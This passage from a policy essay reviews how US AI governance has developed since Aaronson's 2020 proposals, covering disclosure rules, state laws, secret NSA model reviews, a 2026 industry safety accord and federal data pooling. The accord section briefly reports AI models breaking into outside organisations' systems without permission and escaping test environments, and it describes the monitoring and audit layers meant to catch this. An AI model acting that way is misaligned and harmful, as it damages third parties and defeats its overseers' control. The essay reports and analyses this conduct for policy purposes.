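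Kimi's ranking is evidence of Chinese strength in models, but it does not show how far China still depends on foreign chips. The ranking is also awkward for the United States by Aaronson's standard, because a model that a hospital in Nairobi can download and keep is closer to a global public good than one that a foreign government can switch off. Chatham House finds that mistrust of American data governance is pushing middle powers towards open-source models and cloud services under their own control. A major source of that mistrust, which Aaronson's 2020 paper did not discuss, is a 2018 law that lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

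Aaronson has become less certain about how rivalry affects innovation. In 2020 she was confident that Chinese competition invigorated American researchers. Five years later she cited one study in which competition from Chinese imports spurred innovation in Europe, another in which it reduced innovation in the United States, and World Bank research finding that US export controls had reduced innovation in both America and China. She concluded that there was "no clear answer".

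Her warning about foreign talent has proved partly right. The number of international students in the United States did not decline steadily. It recovered after the pandemic and reached a record of nearly 1.2 million in the 2024–25 academic year. In the autumn of 2025, the Institute of International Education's survey of colleges found 17 percent fewer new international students than a year before, though the total fell by only about 1 percent. This fits her view that unwelcoming policies deter people, but the figures cover every subject and do not show that AI laboratories are short of researchers.

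### Helping other countries govern data

Aaronson's third recommendation was for the United States to help countries write *national data plans*, working with the World Bank, the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union and UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Each plan would set out how a country uses its public and personal data and exchanges them across borders. Public data should be open, and personal data should have adequate protection, especially if it can be used to identify, contact or locate a particular person.

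A plan would also have to address who owns and controls data, whether people can move their data between services, whether those who collect and analyse it do so fairly, and who may profit from it. Suppose a foreign company wants to combine a country's hospital records with phone-location data and public disease statistics to build a tool that predicts outbreaks. The government would need to decide whether the records may leave the country, how to protect patients once the company has merged the datasets, and who may sell the result. Aaronson thought each country should answer such questions according to its own norms.

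She recognised that this is a lot to ask of a poor country, where data regulators compete with clinics and schools for money, so she thought the United States had a responsibility to help. She did not estimate the cost or say which American agency should do the work.

The United States has mostly stepped back on trade rules. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support at the World Trade Organization for proposals to guarantee the free flow of data across borders, saying it needed room to regulate at home. The United States also did not join the about 80 governments that settled on the text of an electronic commerce agreement in July 2024. Dropping the data proposals left other countries freer to write the kind of plan Aaronson wanted, but did not help them do so. American officials also continued to object when others used that freedom. Aaronson notes that the US trade office,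 in its 2024 report on trade barriers, criticised seven countries for requiring companies to keep data within their borders.

The US also has fewer means of helping poorer countries. The US Agency for International Development, which had run programmes on digital technology in those countries, stopped delivering foreign aid in July 2025 after the Trump administration dismantled it. The administration's main offer to other countries is now commercial and strategic. At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios proposed partnerships to help countries achieve "strategic autonomy", and 24 governments have joined Pax Silica, an American-backed declaration on secure AI supply chains. A country that joins may find it easier to buy chips and models, but it will still have to work out its own rules for the data that goes into the models.

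## Has Washington made AI companies and its own data use more accountable?

Washington has done little to make AI companies accountable to the public. No general federal law requires them to disclose how they use data, when people are dealing with AI, or how much they invest in AI, although Aaronson recommended all three requirements in 2020. President Biden required the largest developers to report to the government, but President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025 and has since relied on voluntary agreements. Meanwhile, the government has given itself wider access to Americans' personal data.

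### Why Aaronson chose disclosure

Aaronson thought the data giants were hoarding the data people gave them and mixing it to build new services. They also bought so many chips and so much energy that they might be pricing out smaller companies and universities. Her second recommendation was that the United States "demand greater transparency" from them. This would hold the companies to account "without depriving them of significant funds to innovate", whereas large fines or strict rules would leave them less to spend on AI. She expected regulators to learn enough from the disclosures to regulate the companies well, and the public to learn how often it dealt with AI.

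If an insurer uses AI to set premiums, a customer who knows this can ask for a person to check the result, and a regulator who knows what data went into the system can look for discrimination. Disclosure does much less about scarce chips, because knowing who bought them doesn't help a university that cannot afford them. Helping the university would take further action, such as an antitrust case, which may well cost the companies money. Aaronson also did not say who should receive the information or what should happen to a company that withheld it.

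Thierer, who traced the light-touch approach through the Obama and Trump years, prefers "soft law", such as voluntary standards and industry codes, because technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite rules. If a law lists exactly what companies must report about their models, they could soon be reporting things that no longer matter. Compliance also costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google, so a disclosure law could strengthen the large companies Aaronson wanted to restrain, though Congress could exempt small firms. The risk of outdated rules is a good reason to write the law broadly, but it is not an objection to Aaronson's simplest demand, that companies tell customers when they are dealing with a machine, because that requirement will not go out of date.

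Securities law already provides part of what she wanted on investment. It makes companies that sell shares to the public tell investors about their spending and main risks. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Companies that stay private avoid most of this duty, and OpenAI has delayed its own share sale.

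### Who tells whom

The main measures since 2020 differ in who has to disclose and who gets the information.

| Measure | Who discloses | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of December 2020 | Federal agencies | Their own uses of AI | Other agencies and the public |
| Biden's order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of the largest models | Training, security and safety tests | The federal government |
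| California laws that took effect in January 2026 | AI developers | Summaries of training data and, from the largest developers, safety plans | The public |
| Trump's order of June 2026 | Developers who volunteer | New models, for evaluation | The federal government |
| Company accord of September 2026 | Safety teams and auditors at six companies, voluntarily | Whether safety controls work | A committee of each company's board |

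Trump signed the first of these orders eight months after Aaronson's working paper came out. It required agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses, leaving out classified and sensitive ones. Congress made a similar requirement law in 2022, and by 2024 agencies were listing more than 1,700 uses. The lists are real public disclosure, but they cover only the government's own AI. They help a veteran who wants to know whether an agency used AI on a benefits claim, but not the insurer's customer.

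Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. They also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it did in tests where people tried to make it behave dangerously. The order did not make them tell consumers anything. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Three days later Trump signed a new order with instructions for undoing what agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and any policy that rests on an executive order runs the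 same risk of being revoked.

### The fight over state laws

Some states then went further than Washington. One California law requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, which is close to what Aaronson asked for. Another, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and directed the Commerce Department to identify the worst ones, including any that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the order as protecting American AI innovation. Companies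 reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. That takes a court ruling or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a framework for a national AI law.

Preempting state laws need not mean less disclosure. The December order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard to replace conflicting state ones. In June 2026, one frontier developer proposed what it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress would copy recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop the states from adding their own. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan,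 a Democrat, were circulating a draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

A federal copy of those laws would give people in every state the protection Californians have, and would outlast a change of president. It would also stop states from passing stronger ones, which matters because states wrote the disclosure rules that Congress would copy. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, Americans would know less about AI companies than they do now.

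### Reviews in secret

The opening section of the June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises not to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation" but says that advanced AI raises new national security questions. Developers can volunteer to have the government evaluate their new models. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency will develop a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. The NSA will run the evaluations and tell developers and researchers the outcome "as appropriate". A company can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to count as a frontier model.

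In August the White House withheld its evaluation framework from the public. Secrecy is partly justified, because developers who knew the test questions could train a model to pass, and a list of dangerous capabilities might help people who want to do harm. But without revealing the questions, the government could publish the kinds of risk it tests for, how many models it has reviewed and what it does when a model fails. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the NSA treats rival companies alike or whether its reviews find anything.

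Disclosure to the government therefore serves a different purpose from disclosure to the public. Companies can give officials their security plans without revealing the plans to thieves, and officials can act on what they learn. But customers, independent researchers and foreign governments learn nothing from a confidential report. This gap is especially serious by Aaronson's standard, because she wanted AI to benefit people everywhere, and a user in Brazil cannot vote in American elections or see what the NSA finds.

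Confidential review also depends on reviewers being able to report bad news. The Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI is supposed to be independent. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An informal reporting line does not prove that anyone changed a result, but when the results are secret, the public has little other evidence to judge by.

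### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his new name for AI. An order he signed the same day requires agencies to use the term in official documents but keeps the existing legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, but it does not make anyone more accountable.

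*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

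None of the four layers covers how companies use personal data, when they tell customers about AI, or how they invest. The reports go no further than the board, whose members owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A good auditor may still make the models safer, since a board that has been told of a problem in writing will find it hard to claim it didn't know. But Aaronson was asking for accountability to people outside the company, which these reports don't provide.

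Companies sometimes disclose failures when no law requires it. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. These disclosures give some support to soft law. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public learned of those warnings from the newspaper rather than from OpenAI.

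In December the administration and the six companies agreed on dates. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish. Of these items, the companies have agreed to announce only the timetable.

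### One government, one database?

The government has been more ambitious about its own access to data. On March 20, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another to "eliminate information silos" and fight fraud and waste. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Sharing data can help agencies prevent some of these losses. For example, an agency that pays pensions needs to know which recipients have died so it can stop their payments.

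In *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, Aaronson and Michael Moreno, a researcher at her data governance hub, argue that the order leads towards a single federal dataset on Americans. They compare it with a 2014 Chinese plan to share data across agencies and score the creditworthiness of people and companies. Observers thought the Chinese plan had mixed results and had bred corruption and distrust. The New York Times and The New Republic reported that the White House had chosen Palantir, a data analytics company, to build the American database. Palantir said the reports were wrong, and the White House had released few details.

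Their most practical objection is that one combined dataset is easier to steal than many separate ones. AI also makes it easier to identify the person in a supposedly anonymous record. Officials could build detailed profiles of Americans and use them against groups that were out of favour. People who feared this might lie on government forms or stop answering, which would damage the public data that Aaronson had praised the first Trump administration for opening up. Their suggestion that companies might then buy fewer US government bonds goes too far, because investors have many stronger reasons to buy or avoid them.

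The American order has a much narrower aim than the Chinese system. It shares records to catch fraud rather than to shape citizens' morals, and it does not create a scoring system. The danger is that a later official could use the same dataset for something else. Aaronson and Moreno write that the dataset "appears to violate US law", specifically the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act requires agencies to justify each set of personal records, limit its use and let people see their own files. But it allows "routine" disclosures that are compatible with the reason for collecting the data. Whether agencies are breaking the law depends largely on how broadly they interpret "routine".

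Agencies can also look for fraud without pooling all their records. A 1988 amendment to the Act lets two agencies compare records by computer under a written agreement. A pension office could check its list against death records, keep the matches and discard the rest. This would identify pensioners who have died without building a file on everyone else. The administration's argument is therefore a much better case for comparing records than for storing them together.

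Aaronson and Moreno want Congress to forbid a unified dataset, narrow the "routine" exception and bar agencies from using personal data to track people or discriminate against them. They would also require the government to report quarterly on how it uses AI to analyse personal data and who is responsible. This reporting requirement applies Recommendation 2 to the government, in more detail than Aaronson gave for companies in 2020.

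They hoped that alarm about the order would finally get Congress to act, and noted that Trahan was already gathering ideas for updating the 1974 law. But Congress does not appear to have passed a general privacy law by December 2026. The bills that came closest, in 2022 and 2024, never reached a full House vote. The gap Aaronson complained about in 2020 therefore seems to have remained open under presidents of both parties.

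### Asking the public

In 2020 Aaronson criticised the Trump administration for consulting businesses about AI but not ethicists or workers. Biden's 2023 order led to a consultation on whether developers should make the weights of powerful models, the numbers a model learns in training, widely available. Anyone could take part, but Aaronson was not much happier with it.

Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, examined a public consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). She sorted the roughly 300 people and organisations that replied by how they described themselves, then looked at what the agency did with their comments. The NTIA had asked some 52 questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. It had not publicised the consultation widely, and few respondents were ordinary consumers. Its final report, in July 2024, gave no details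 of the public response.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared this consultation with ones in Australia and Colombia. The American consultation drew 326 comments, of which 241 came from individuals, 81 of them anonymous. Australia received 510 submissions and also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Colombia received 73 replies, 42 of them from academics. None of the governments publicized its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno judged that none had responded properly to the comments it received.

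The authors stress that less than one percent of the population took part in each country. The American share was far smaller than that, since 326 comments is about one for every million people. But the main problem is that the commenters chose themselves, so their views may not represent the public's. A random sample of 326 people would estimate the opinion of the whole country to within about five or six percentage points, because the margin of error is roughly one divided by the square root of the sample size. Participation by one percent of Americans would also be impractical, because no agency could carefully read more than three million comments.

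Most people who replied to the NTIA seemed to favour open AI models. But in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23 percent were in favour of making powerful models open source, 47 percent were against and 30 percent did not know. The questions were not identical, and polls on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on wording, but an official who took the comments for public opinion would probably have misjudged which side had more support.

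It is harder to show that officials did not listen to the commenters. The NTIA's report recommended against restricting open weights for now, which is broadly what most commenters wanted. They may have persuaded the agency, or it may already have held that view. People cannot tell which, because the agency did not explain what it did with the comments. Aaronson's complaint about this is fair even if officials did read them.

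Aaronson and Moreno conclude that such consultations are unlikely to build trust in AI or in how governments control it. Their evidence can show who replied and whether a government answered, but they did not measure trust before or after the consultations. They also chose countries that publish the comments they receive, so the three countries may be more open than most. To test the claim, a government could randomly invite some citizens to a consultation, reply to what they said, and later compare their trust in officials with that of people it did not invite.

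A University of Toronto institute surveyed 24,000 people in 21 countries in 2023, and Aaronson and Moreno report that only 21 percent trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Three years later, the White House based its accord on self-regulation.
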